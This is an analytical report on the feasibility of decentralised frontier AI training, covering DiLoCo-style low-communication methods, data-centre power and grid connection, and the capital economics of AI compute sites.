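Splitting a model's layers between sites does not by itself alter the calculation, so a pipeline that sends exact numbers and waits for every result is slower but loses no quality. Pluralis's compression can affect quality because it restricts what one layer can pass to the next. Epoch AI judges that bandwidth-saving methods in general have caused a modest loss of quality so far, but adds that developers have not yet tried many of them at scale.

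### The penalty for more groups

Charles and colleagues made the most careful comparison of DiLoCo with data parallelism. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight groups. Every run at a given size used the same amount of data, and they tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method. The groups synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with data parallelism.

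| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the model gets larger. The researchers later trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. At those sizes, training with two groups did better than data parallelism, as expected from the trend.

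A 1% difference in loss is significant because lowering the loss even slightly takes a lot of extra computing. Epoch AI concludes from these results that going from one group to eight raises the loss as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. The penalty relative to data parallelism is somewhat smaller for the largest model. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.326 at 2.4 billion parameters and 2.460 at 1.3 billion, with 3.4 times less computing for the smaller model. Eight groups reached 2.351 with the larger model, about a fifth of the way between those two losses, which corresponds to cutting compute by a factor of roughly 1.25. The same calculation at 550 million parameters gives a factor of about 1.4.

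Pooled networks might need thousands of groups. If every eightfold increase in groups multiplies the computing needed for the same quality by 1.5, then 10,000 groups (about 8^4.4) would need about six times as much as one group (1.5^4.4). Epoch AI made this extrapolation and calls its method naive. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight groups, so the estimate goes more than a thousandfold beyond the range they tested.

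The outcome could be worse. In the original DiLoCo experiments, 64 groups used eight times as much computing in total as eight groups, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports that updates from different groups are almost at right angles, so they largely fail to reinforce each other when averaged. The average of M such updates is 1/√M as long as a single update, which is about 35% with eight groups and would be 1% with 10,000.

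The team's remedy is to average the lengths and directions of the groups' updates separately, then multiply the two averages. This restores the length of the combined update but not the agreement between the groups. With 16 groups, it raised the average image score of a 2-billion-parameter model from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 37.6 scored with eight groups.

Batch size also limits the number of groups. DiLoCo divides each batch among them, so 10,000 groups sharing DeepSeek v3's largest batch of 63 million tokens would get only 6,300 tokens each. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than data parallelism does, but the increase may not be enough for thousands of groups.

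On the other hand, the penalty fell steadily as models grew, and a frontier model is hundreds of times larger than any in the table. Nobody has measured which effect is larger when both the model and the number of groups are large. Even the results for few groups depend on how well developers tune the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* cites a contrary finding from *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), in which a DiLoCo model was worse than its data-parallel counterpart after pre-training, and later training did not close the gap.

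### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the earlier versions, every group still has to wait for the slowest one when they synchronise. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, removes this wait. A central program called the syncer holds the shared parameters and collects fragments from the groups that are ready. It can proceed with only one ready group, but it waits briefly for the others when the schedule allows. It also gives more weight to groups that have processed more data since their last update. A group that breaks down drops out of the average, and when it returns it copies recent parameters from a working group.

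In a simulation of training a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites, with one second of calculation per step, data parallelism needed 198 Gbps of bandwidth to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbps, or 0.84 Gbps with 4-bit updates, which is less than 1/200 of what data parallelism needed.

A real run followed, training a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports connections of 2–5 Gbps between them. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the groups in one data centre, because each exchange finished within a single training step. Data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large data-parallel run would reserve more bandwidth. The result still shows that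 DiLoCo can work over connections that data centres already have.

The team reported the speed of the 12-billion-parameter run but not its quality. Their largest quality comparison was at 9 billion parameters, where Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text tests against 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 on image tests against 56.2. It also scored slightly lower on images at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. In a longer run, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the image scores were practically equal, so more training data seems to narrow the gap.

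The method also limits the damage from hardware failures. The team assumed that each chip fails about once a year, which means a failure every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. They simulated goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. An elastic system can continue with fewer chips after a failure, but it has to pause while it rearranges them.

| Method | Goodput with 150,000 chips | Goodput with 1.2 million chips |
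|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 72% | 27% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | 98% | 88% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 groups | 99% | 93% |

With eight groups, a failure interrupts only an eighth of the chips. The cluster of 1.2 million chips therefore behaves like eight clusters of 150,000, and it has the same 88% goodput as one elastic cluster of 150,000. Google DeepMind's announcement compares the 88% with 27%, but elastic training, which Google used for Gemini 2.5, is a fairer comparison. The failure rate was chosen arbitrarily, and the real experiments ran on thousands of chips, not a million.

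Another experiment mixed two generations of Google's chips, TPU v6e and TPU v5p. The slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18%, and the researchers added further random differences in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight groups, goodput was 84%. When it went ahead with whichever group finished first, goodput rose to 100% but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The grace period brought the score back to 37.0 with no loss of goodput. Independent owners will rarely have identical chips, so a pooled network would need something like this grace period.

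The team also tested whether a run could use spare chips that come and go. A 2-billion-parameter model was trained on four groups of chips, with up to twelve more joining for part of the time. The extra groups cut the training time by 38%, compared with 20% for data parallelism with the same additions. With smaller additions, data parallelism became slower because it had to stop and send the model to each new group. Training that can use spare chips this way benefits owners with idle chips at many sites, such as Google.

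### The effect of distance

Distance alone has little effect on these methods. Suppose two groups train a 32-billion-parameter model at sites 9,000 miles apart, connected at 25 Gbps.

Bandwidth is a much bigger constraint than distance when copies of a model exchange data. Sending 32 billion 16-bit numbers at 25 Gbps takes about 20 seconds, while light needs only about 100 milliseconds to travel through fibre between opposite sides of the Earth, about 12,400 miles apart. With plain data parallelism, the chips would lose those 20 seconds at every step. A group that synchronises every 100 steps of 10 seconds each would lose at most 2% of its time.

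### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Most of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts at tasks. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

The chips that do this work occasionally receive a new version of the model and send back text. For a 32-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers, a new version is 512 billion bits, which take about eight and a half minutes to download at 1 Gbps. An attempt of 10,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, is only 40 kilobytes, which a home connection with an upload speed of 60 Mbps could send in about 5 milliseconds. The attempts are independent, so a slow computer delays only its own attempts.

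In asynchronous reinforcement learning, chips keep working with a slightly outdated version of the model while the new one is being sent to them. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described at the end of 2025 as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run up to then. The run started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and more than 800 computers contributed attempts at training problems.

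Prime Intellect also discarded groups of attempts that had all received the same score. If every attempt at a mathematics problem succeeds, or every one fails, the scores give no basis for encouraging one attempt over another. Discarding these groups meant producing more attempts for each update, so this step took four times as much computing as the training itself. About 80% of the computing therefore went to producing attempts, which tolerates slow connections.

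Contributors still need enough memory to run the model. At 16 bits per parameter, QwQ-32B takes up 64 gigabytes, more than a typical consumer graphics card has. In SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data, Prime Intellect reduced the memory each computer needed by splitting a model's layers among several computers. But the company returned to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger model also trained with asynchronous reinforcement learning.

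### How far this weakens premise 1

Premise 1, that chips train better on fast shared links, still holds within each group. Between groups, low-communication methods reduce the required bandwidth by a factor of 100 or more. With two to eight groups, the loss in quality ranges from nothing to the equivalent of losing about a third of the computing.

The evidence on how much quality is lost this way comes from small models. The largest run by computing used in Decoupled DiLoCo's quality comparisons trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the computing used for Grok 4. Covenant AI's run with 72 billion parameters shows that such training is possible with larger models. Measuring the loss of quality is harder, because it takes a second, conventional run on the same data, which roughly doubles the expense.

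The companies with the largest clusters are also developing these methods. DiLoCo and its main successors come from Google. Meta's distributed optimisation team produced *SNOO* (2025), which studies an outer optimiser of the same type. Such optimisers can be useful even at a single site. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo with one group, which saves no communication, reached a slightly lower loss than data parallelism at every size they tested. Google presents Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to use older chips and spare capacity across its data centres, but its publications on the method do not name a released model trained with it.

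The penalty for using more groups also favours large owners. A company with five campuses can make each one a group, and with five groups the penalty is small and shrinks as models grow. A network of small owners must either run thousands of groups, for which nobody has measured the penalty, or form fewer groups whose members share a model over slow links. Low-communication training therefore makes it less important to have all the chips in one place, but it still helps to have many at each site.

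## Electricity: why power favours many sites but large buyers

Few places have enough electricity, which gives companies a reason to spread training over many sites. This might also let smaller owners compete, which would weaken premise 2, that only very large operators can build and run frontier capacity. But that would happen only if smaller owners can get their own grid connections, contracts and generators.

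A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). A site that draws 1 GW uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

### The largest sites and their growth

At the end of November 2026, the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Data centers*. IT power is the capacity the computing equipment needs, and cooling and other systems add 20–50%.

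| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Epoch AI derives these figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of sites close together in the ranking is uncertain. The largest site has only about 8% of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks.

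Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months (a factor of 2.3 a year), and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven (a factor of 3.3), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This implies that the record sites get about 1.4 times as much computing from each watt every year, mostly because of newer chips. That improvement is far too slow to stop demand for power from growing.

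If the power record kept doubling at that rate, it would pass 2.5 GW in autumn 2027 and 5 GW in mid-2028. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be the largest of the sites already under construction, reaching 2,263 MW in 2028. The growth of single sites will slow unless developers start and finish larger projects quickly.

### How a site gets a grid connection

A developer that wants grid power files an interconnection request with a location, a number of megawatts and a date. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then simulate the network at its most stressed hours with the new load added. If a line or transformer would overload, they list the equipment the grid needs. The developer then agrees to pay some of the cost and waits for the utility to install the equipment.

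Requests for more than 200 MW of power take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's 2025 study of long-distance training. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites waits of seven to ten years at some utilities and transformer delivery times of two to five years, up from less than one year in 2020. By contrast, SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had about 946 MW of IT power there by mid-June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A developer that can build in 16 months has a strong incentive to avoid a wait of more than four and a half years.

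Speculative requests make the queue longer. Developers sometimes file for the same campus at several substations to keep their options open, according to Clean Power Press (2026). By August 2026, developers had asked for about 474 GW of connections from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that this was more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and that data centres made up about 90% of the requests. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue before any new connections went ahead.

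In September, the Texas utility commission adopted connection rules milder than those it first proposed. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The fee would have discouraged developers from holding places they did not intend to use, but it would also have been harder for a small developer with one project to afford than for a company with dozens.

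Federal regulators are trying to shorten the wait elsewhere. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large users. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, proposed studying new power plants and large users together in one year. That would shorten the study, but the utility would still have to build whatever the study found necessary.

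Very large sites also run into the limits of transmission lines. Epoch AI puts the long-distance capacity of even the strongest American corridors, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, at 6–7 GW. SpaceX has asked for up to 6 GW for a proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, which is about what one such corridor can carry. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the company cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades. That is $600,000 per megawatt, compared with the roughly $38 million per megawatt that Epoch AI's figures imply for construction and chips at Colossus 2. Permission and construction time are therefore bigger obstacles than the cost of grid upgrades.

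### Deposits, minimum payments and the risk of default

A utility recovers the cost of a line or power plant over decades. If it builds for a data centre whose owner goes bankrupt after five years, its other customers may have to pay. Epoch AI thinks this risk is one likely reason OpenAI and Anthropic historically had larger partners build data centres for them. The risk also gives utilities a reason to prefer several smaller loads, since they can more easily find a new customer for 100 MW than for 2 GW.

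Large-load tariffs transfer this risk to the data centre through long contracts, proof of credit, deposits and minimum payments. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved such a tariff for AEP Ohio. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. If the charges covered by this rule came to $150,000 per megawatt a year, a 1 GW customer would owe at least $127.5 million a year, or about $1.5 billion over 12 years.

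Amazon or Microsoft can back that promise with its general revenue. A smaller company usually needs a tenant that has already agreed to rent the data centre, or a richer company to guarantee its payments. Both pay the same tariff per megawatt, but a lender or utility will ask the smaller company for more security.

### On-site generation

A developer can avoid most of the queue by generating electricity on its own land, and Colossus 2 is the clearest case. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates that the site can generate about 1,300 MW, while SpaceXAI's grid supply in the area was 300 MW and served only the older Colossus 1. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, so Colossus 2 has passed what then looked like a practical limit.

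SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI thinks this may have been to get them approved faster. Running turbines at this scale requires access to a large gas pipeline. Developers also tend to treat on-site gas as a stopgap. Musk wrote on 29 November 2026 that a 500-kilovolt link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, would add almost 1 GW at Colossus 2. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA has not confirmed an amount or a date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW.

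Others are copying the approach of generating power on site. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest campuses proposed in the first half of 2026 still included fully off-grid generation, although combinations of grid and on-site power were becoming more common.

On-site power has an economy of scale because generators break down, and a larger site needs proportionally fewer spares. Suppose a turbine produces 20 MW. A 20 MW site needs one turbine and a second as a backup, so it buys twice the capacity it uses. A 1 GW site needs 50 turbines and might keep five spares, which adds only 10%. The small site could reduce its disadvantage by using several smaller engines, or avoid it by keeping a grid connection as the backup. But a site with a good grid connection has less reason to generate its own power.

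### Spare capacity at existing plants

Utilities build for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so much of the grid's capacity is idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues calculated how much new demand the existing American grid could serve if the new users cut their consumption during those hours.

As a simplified example, suppose a region's planners are prepared to serve 100 GW, and developers add data centres that draw a constant 10 GW. In 8,700 hours of the year, everyone else uses less than 90 GW, so the data centres can run at full power. In the other 60 hours, everyone else uses an average of 93 GW, so the data centres must cut their use by an average of 3 GW. Over the year, they lose 180 gigawatt-hours out of a possible 87,600, or about 0.2%.

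Norris and colleagues examined the real system across 22 balancing authorities, the regional bodies that match supply and demand. Together these cover 95% of the country's peak load. The study found room for 76 GW of new load if new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption, equal to about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Interruptions would last 1.7 hours on average, and in almost 90% of the affected hours the new users could keep at least half of their load. If they gave up 1%, there would be room for 126 GW.

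The 76 GW is nearly four times the 20.4 GW that Epoch AI's 99 tracked sites could draw, including cooling. The estimate ignores the limits of transmission lines, so in that respect it is an upper bound. A region may have enough power plants but no way to bring 500 MW to a particular site. Norris and colleagues also leave out how long power plants take to start and stop, and warn against concluding that the country needs no new plants or lines.

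This spare capacity is scattered. The best location Epoch AI found among gas plants for its 23-site network was the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, which has about 800 MW to spare and produces only 2% of what it could in a year. No single site of the 23 could have supplied Colossus 2. If companies build networks of this size, Epoch AI expects individual sites to range from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

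Google already spreads its computing power across many sites in this way, though electricity is probably not the only reason. Epoch AI's June 2026 list of sites gives figures for 13 operating Google data centres, which add up to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is more than twice the capacity of the largest single site in the world, which had about 760,000. The largest of the 13 Google sites had 310,000, less than half as much.

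### What a 20 MW buyer and a 1 GW buyer can obtain

At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, a site with 20 MW of IT power supports about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and it would take 62 such sites to match Colossus 2. The spare locations in Epoch AI's design are much larger, at 300–800 MW each. At $38 million per megawatt, even a 300 MW site would cost more than $11 billion, so although the design uses many sites, only a rich company could fill them with chips.

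The price of electricity itself gives large buyers little advantage. Galileo Research (2026) lists a contract under which Amazon buys 1,920 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for $18 billion over 17 years. If Amazon took the full amount for the whole term, it would pay about $63 per megawatt-hour. Suppose a small buyer pays a third more, or $84. With 40% extra for cooling and other systems, a megawatt of computing equipment running all year uses about 12,300 megawatt-hours, so the small buyer pays roughly $260,000 more a year. The equipment and building cost about $7.6 million a year if the owner spreads $38 million over five years. The small buyer's total cost is therefore about 3% higher.

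If finished chips sit idle for a year because power is not yet available, the owner loses most of that $7.6 million, nearly 30 times the yearly difference in electricity bills. The owner can avoid this loss by ordering chips later, but then also enters the market later.

Small sites have some clear advantages in getting power quickly. A 20 MW load can often use an existing substation, and it falls outside many of the new rules. It is below AEP Ohio's 25 MW threshold, and the law firm Troutman notes that the disclosure and curtailment duties in Texas's Senate Bill 6 start at 75 MW. But size thresholds can also exclude small sites from new privileges. According to Leodex's *FERC Orders Grid Operators to Accelerate AI Data Center Connections*, the faster routes in FERC's orders are for users above 20 MW. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, has also created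 special routes for "high impact" large loads, which FERC approved in 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026).

Large buyers can also bring new supply. In November 2026, several grid operators proposed rules for users that bring their own generating capacity. A company that needs 1 GW can sign a contract that pays for a new power plant, while a 20 MW buyer can take at most a small share of one. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building ten gas plants to serve Meta's Hyperion campus, according to TensorFeed's *AI infrastructure*.

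Regulators have so far limited how much priority large users can gain by adding new supply. PJM wanted to be able to cut off large users that lacked matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). If FERC had approved the plan, buyers that could finance power plants would have had more reliable electricity than those that could not.

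Flexibility depends less on an owner's size. Any owner can accept 22 hours of lost work a year, which is 0.25% of a site's output whether the site is small or large. An owner with many sites can also move urgent work from a region where the grid is under strain to another region. The Nicholas Institute at Duke University, where Norris and colleagues did their study, reports that Google has agreed with TVA and Indiana Michigan Power to shift or reduce its data centres' demand at such times.

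Some companies smaller than the hyperscalers have secured hundreds of megawatts of power. Epoch AI's list includes Fluidstack's Lake Mariner site, which had 20,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and was due to reach 270,000 a year later. CoreWeave and Nscale own other sites on the list. But the users that Epoch AI names are mostly very large companies: Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 at Lake Mariner, and Microsoft at CoreWeave's Helios site and Nscale's site in Portugal. Having such a tenant makes it much easier to satisfy a utility or a lender.

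### Local opposition

Public hostility makes giant campuses harder to build. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. It also cites a Pew survey in which the share who considered data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer.

Giant projects attract the most organised resistance. Arizona's attorney general asked Cochise County to delay its December vote on SpaceX's 6 GW campus. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an order on hyperscale data centres in July 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reports that the Tonawanda Seneca tribe and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, are fighting in court against a 500 MW project near the tribe's land, and that the state had not decided whether the order covers the project.

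A 20 MW building is less conspicuous than a hyperscale site, and an order aimed at hyperscale sites may not affect it. But a pause on grid connections can stop small and large projects alike, as the Texas audit did for every data centre in the queue. A large company can survive losing a campus by moving its chips to another, while an owner with only one site may lose its whole business.

### Power and premise 2

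Small sites are easier to connect to the grid than giant ones, but large owners can use small sites too. A company with the credit to sign for 1 GW can spread it across ten 100 MW sites, while a company that can afford only 20 MW cannot sign for a giant site. The pressure to disperse therefore first affects where computing is located, rather than who owns it. Some sites above 1 GW are now running, so this pressure probably becomes decisive only at several gigawatts, and on-site gas generation may raise that threshold.

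For electricity alone, premise 2 is too strong if it means that small operators cannot get power at a competitive cost. At 20 MW they can, paying perhaps a few per cent more and sometimes waiting less time. But frontier-scale power requires either one enormous connection or dozens of smaller ones, and commitments to pay for a decade or more. Many independent owners could hold the smaller connections between them, but only if each can find a utility willing to trust it to pay, or a guarantor that does not demand control of the chips in return.

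## Capital: falling unit costs, entry thresholds and the price of money

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI site. Most of the money goes on chips, which a small company can buy by the rack. Small owners may therefore pay little more per hour of computing than large ones do, but still be unable to afford enough hours for a frontier run.

### The cost of a one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical 1 GW site in the United States at $38 billion and the running costs at $0.9 billion a year. To add the two together, analysts turn the upfront cost into a yearly charge. This covers both the wear on the equipment and the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. For an asset that costs K and lasts n years, with an interest rate r, the formula is:

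yearly charge = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI's cost model counts 24% of the purchase price of servers and network equipment as an annual cost, and 13% for buildings and power equipment. The total is $8.5 billion a year. The split below is calculated from the model's published totals and rates, so the smaller items are approximate.

| Part of the site | Upfront cost | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
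|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Network | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Buildings, power equipment and cooling | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes and water | – | $0.3 billion | 4% |

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a similar breakdown from the research firm Bernstein, which estimates that electrical and mechanical systems make up nearly a third of the upfront cost, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for backup power supplies. Actual projects come close to the model's total. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of the Abilene site at $32 billion, or about $39 million for each of its current 824 megawatts of IT power.

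Sites with the newest chips cost more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the manufacturer Foxconn that a one-gigawatt site using Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation would cost $47 billion. Of that, $32 billion would go to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Each new rack does more work, so the higher site cost does not mean that computing is getting more expensive.

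### The cost of a chip-hour, and why occupancy matters

Colossus 2 and Abilene each have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power. A 1 GW site with that ratio provides about 10.5 billion H100-equivalent-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year. If the site costs $8.5 billion a year, each H100-equivalent-hour costs about 81 cents.

The estimate depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. That is $1.24 or 67 cents per hour.

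The 81 cents is the cost of having a chip available for an hour, whether or not anyone uses it. Occupancy is the share of the time that chips have work to do. About 75 cents of the hourly cost stays the same when a chip is idle, and a busy chip uses about 8 cents' worth of electricity per hour. If idle chips used no electricity, the cost of each hour of actual use would be:

cost per used hour = 75 cents ÷ occupancy + 8 cents

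The chip costs $1.96 per used hour at 40% occupancy and $1.02 at 80% in the same building. In practice, idle chips draw some power, so the difference is slightly larger. The think tank IFP concludes that AI data centres have to run around the clock because chips are expensive relative to electricity.

### Technical economies of scale

An operator with many customers can keep its chips busier because customers' needs rise and fall at different times. Suppose each customer needs 1,000 H100-equivalents on average, with a standard deviation of 500, and that customers' needs vary independently. To meet total demand about 98% of the time, an operator must have spare capacity equal to two standard deviations of total demand. With N customers, it needs 1,000 × N + 1,000 × √N chips.

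| Customers | Chips needed | Occupancy | Cost per used hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 50% | $1.58 |
| 25 | 30,000 | 83% | $0.98 |
| 100 | 110,000 | 91% | $0.91 |
| 2,500 | 2,550,000 | 98% | $0.85 |

Most of the saving comes at the smaller sizes. The operator with 100 customers needs a site of about 90 MW, and growing to more than 2 GW would cut its costs by only another 7%. Real customers tend to be busy at the same times of day, so the savings are probably smaller at every size. Frontier training hardly benefits from this kind of sharing, because one job can occupy the chips for months.

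Large sites can save little on staff and maintenance. In Epoch AI's model, running costs other than electricity make up about 4% of total cost. Even if a small site needed twice as many staff and repairs per megawatt, its unit cost would rise by at most about 4%.

Buildings are a larger expense, but the recent savings there come from fitting more computing into each square metre, which smaller companies can also do. According to the consultancy Analysys Mason (2026), 100 MW of equipment that once needed more than 10,000 racks now fits into fewer than 1,000. Neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, therefore need much less floor space.

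Chip design is the clearest technical economy of scale, because a design costs the same however many chips the company makes. A hypothetical company that spends $2 billion on a design and saves $4,000 per chip would need 500,000 chips to break even, roughly enough to fill a 1 GW site. Among the four largest owners, Google held the most AI computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's own TPU chips. Being very large does not guarantee success, however, as Microsoft and Meta also design chips but produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

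Part of the saving comes from avoiding a supplier's profit. Bernstein estimates that for each gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the factories that make the processors receive about $1.1 billion, while the servers cost about $21 billion. Memory, other components and assembly account for some of the difference, and the rest includes Nvidia's margin. Smaller companies can sometimes share the benefit by renting chips, though the operator still owns them. Business Chief's *Big Tech Earnings* reports that Amazon's own chips, including its general-purpose processors, bring in revenue at a rate of $20 billion a year.

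### Bulk prices, early deliveries and cheaper loans

Large buyers can also negotiate better terms, which lowers their costs without making their sites more efficient. Since servers are 60% of the yearly cost, a 10% discount on them would reduce the total by 6%. Chip suppliers do not publish the discounts they give. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* lists a price of about $450,000 for a popular eight-chip Nvidia server, but mentions undisclosed bulk discounts as one reason nobody knows what Chinese buyers would pay.

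When chips are scarce, receiving them early may be worth as much as a discount. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100 MW site worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Opening a year late costs the owner about $543 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubles. The model covers delays of any kind, so it gives only a rough idea of what receiving chips early is worth.

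The price of money could make a bigger difference. If the IT equipment lasts five years and the buildings last 15, the 1 GW site in the first table would cost about $8.0 billion a year with financing at 6%. At 12%, it would cost $9.6 billion, or 20% more. A company with a long record of profits can borrow at lower rates than a new one, and may be able to build from its own earnings. As with power contracts, a reliable tenant can narrow the gap between them.

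A small owner that pays 12% for capital, gets no bulk discount and needs twice the staff and maintenance per megawatt would therefore pay roughly 30% more per chip-hour than a large one. Only 4 percentage points of that come from the size of the site. Independent owners could form a buying group to get discounts, but a lender would still assess whether each owner, or a guarantor, could repay the loan.

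Even a 30% disadvantage would not drive small operators out of business at 2026 prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a full 100 MW site brings in nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year, while costs are about $850 million a year, based on Epoch AI's figures. The revenue estimate is much less certain than the costs, as the Carnegie researchers acknowledge, and a chip shortage may be keeping prices high.

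### Minimum efficient scale

There is little direct evidence on how unit costs change with the size of a site. Epoch AI's 1 GW model gives a cost of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, 21% less than the $10.8 million in the 100 MW model on which it is based. But the 1 GW model also uses newer servers and many updated prices, so the difference is very weak evidence that larger sites are cheaper per megawatt.

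The cost breakdown gives a better indication. Apart from discounts, servers cost about the same per rack at any site, so technical economies mostly affect the other 40% of the yearly cost. If a 100 MW site paid 25% more per megawatt for everything except servers, its total cost would be 10% higher. *The Compute Coalition* applies similar reasoning to countries. Most of the capital goes on IT equipment, which costs about the same worldwide, so differences in land and labour costs have little effect on a project's returns.

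Minimum efficient scale for a single site is therefore probably around 100 MW, and may be lower. For a company that designs its own chips, it is at least several times higher. Epoch AI's design for a ten-gigawatt run suggests that a group of medium-sized sites can also be economical, since connecting 23 sites of 300–800 MW would add less than 1% to construction costs. But the design assumes the same construction price per megawatt at every site, so it doesn't show whether smaller sites would cost more per megawatt to build.

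### The entry threshold and how to meet it

At $38 million per megawatt, a 100 MW site costs $3.8 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a site of that size as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. A 1 GW site costs $38 billion, and an owner with $3.8 billion has no cheaper way to build one.

The entry threshold keeps rising. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's first Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware. On that trend, the largest at the end of November 2026 would have about $20 billion. The servers and network at Colossus 2 would cost about $30 billion at Epoch AI's prices, so the threshold has probably risen faster than the trend. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system's hardware will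 cost $200 billion in 2030.

Owners whose budgets grow more slowly fall behind even if they use their chips efficiently. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. In the study's dataset, companies' share of total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

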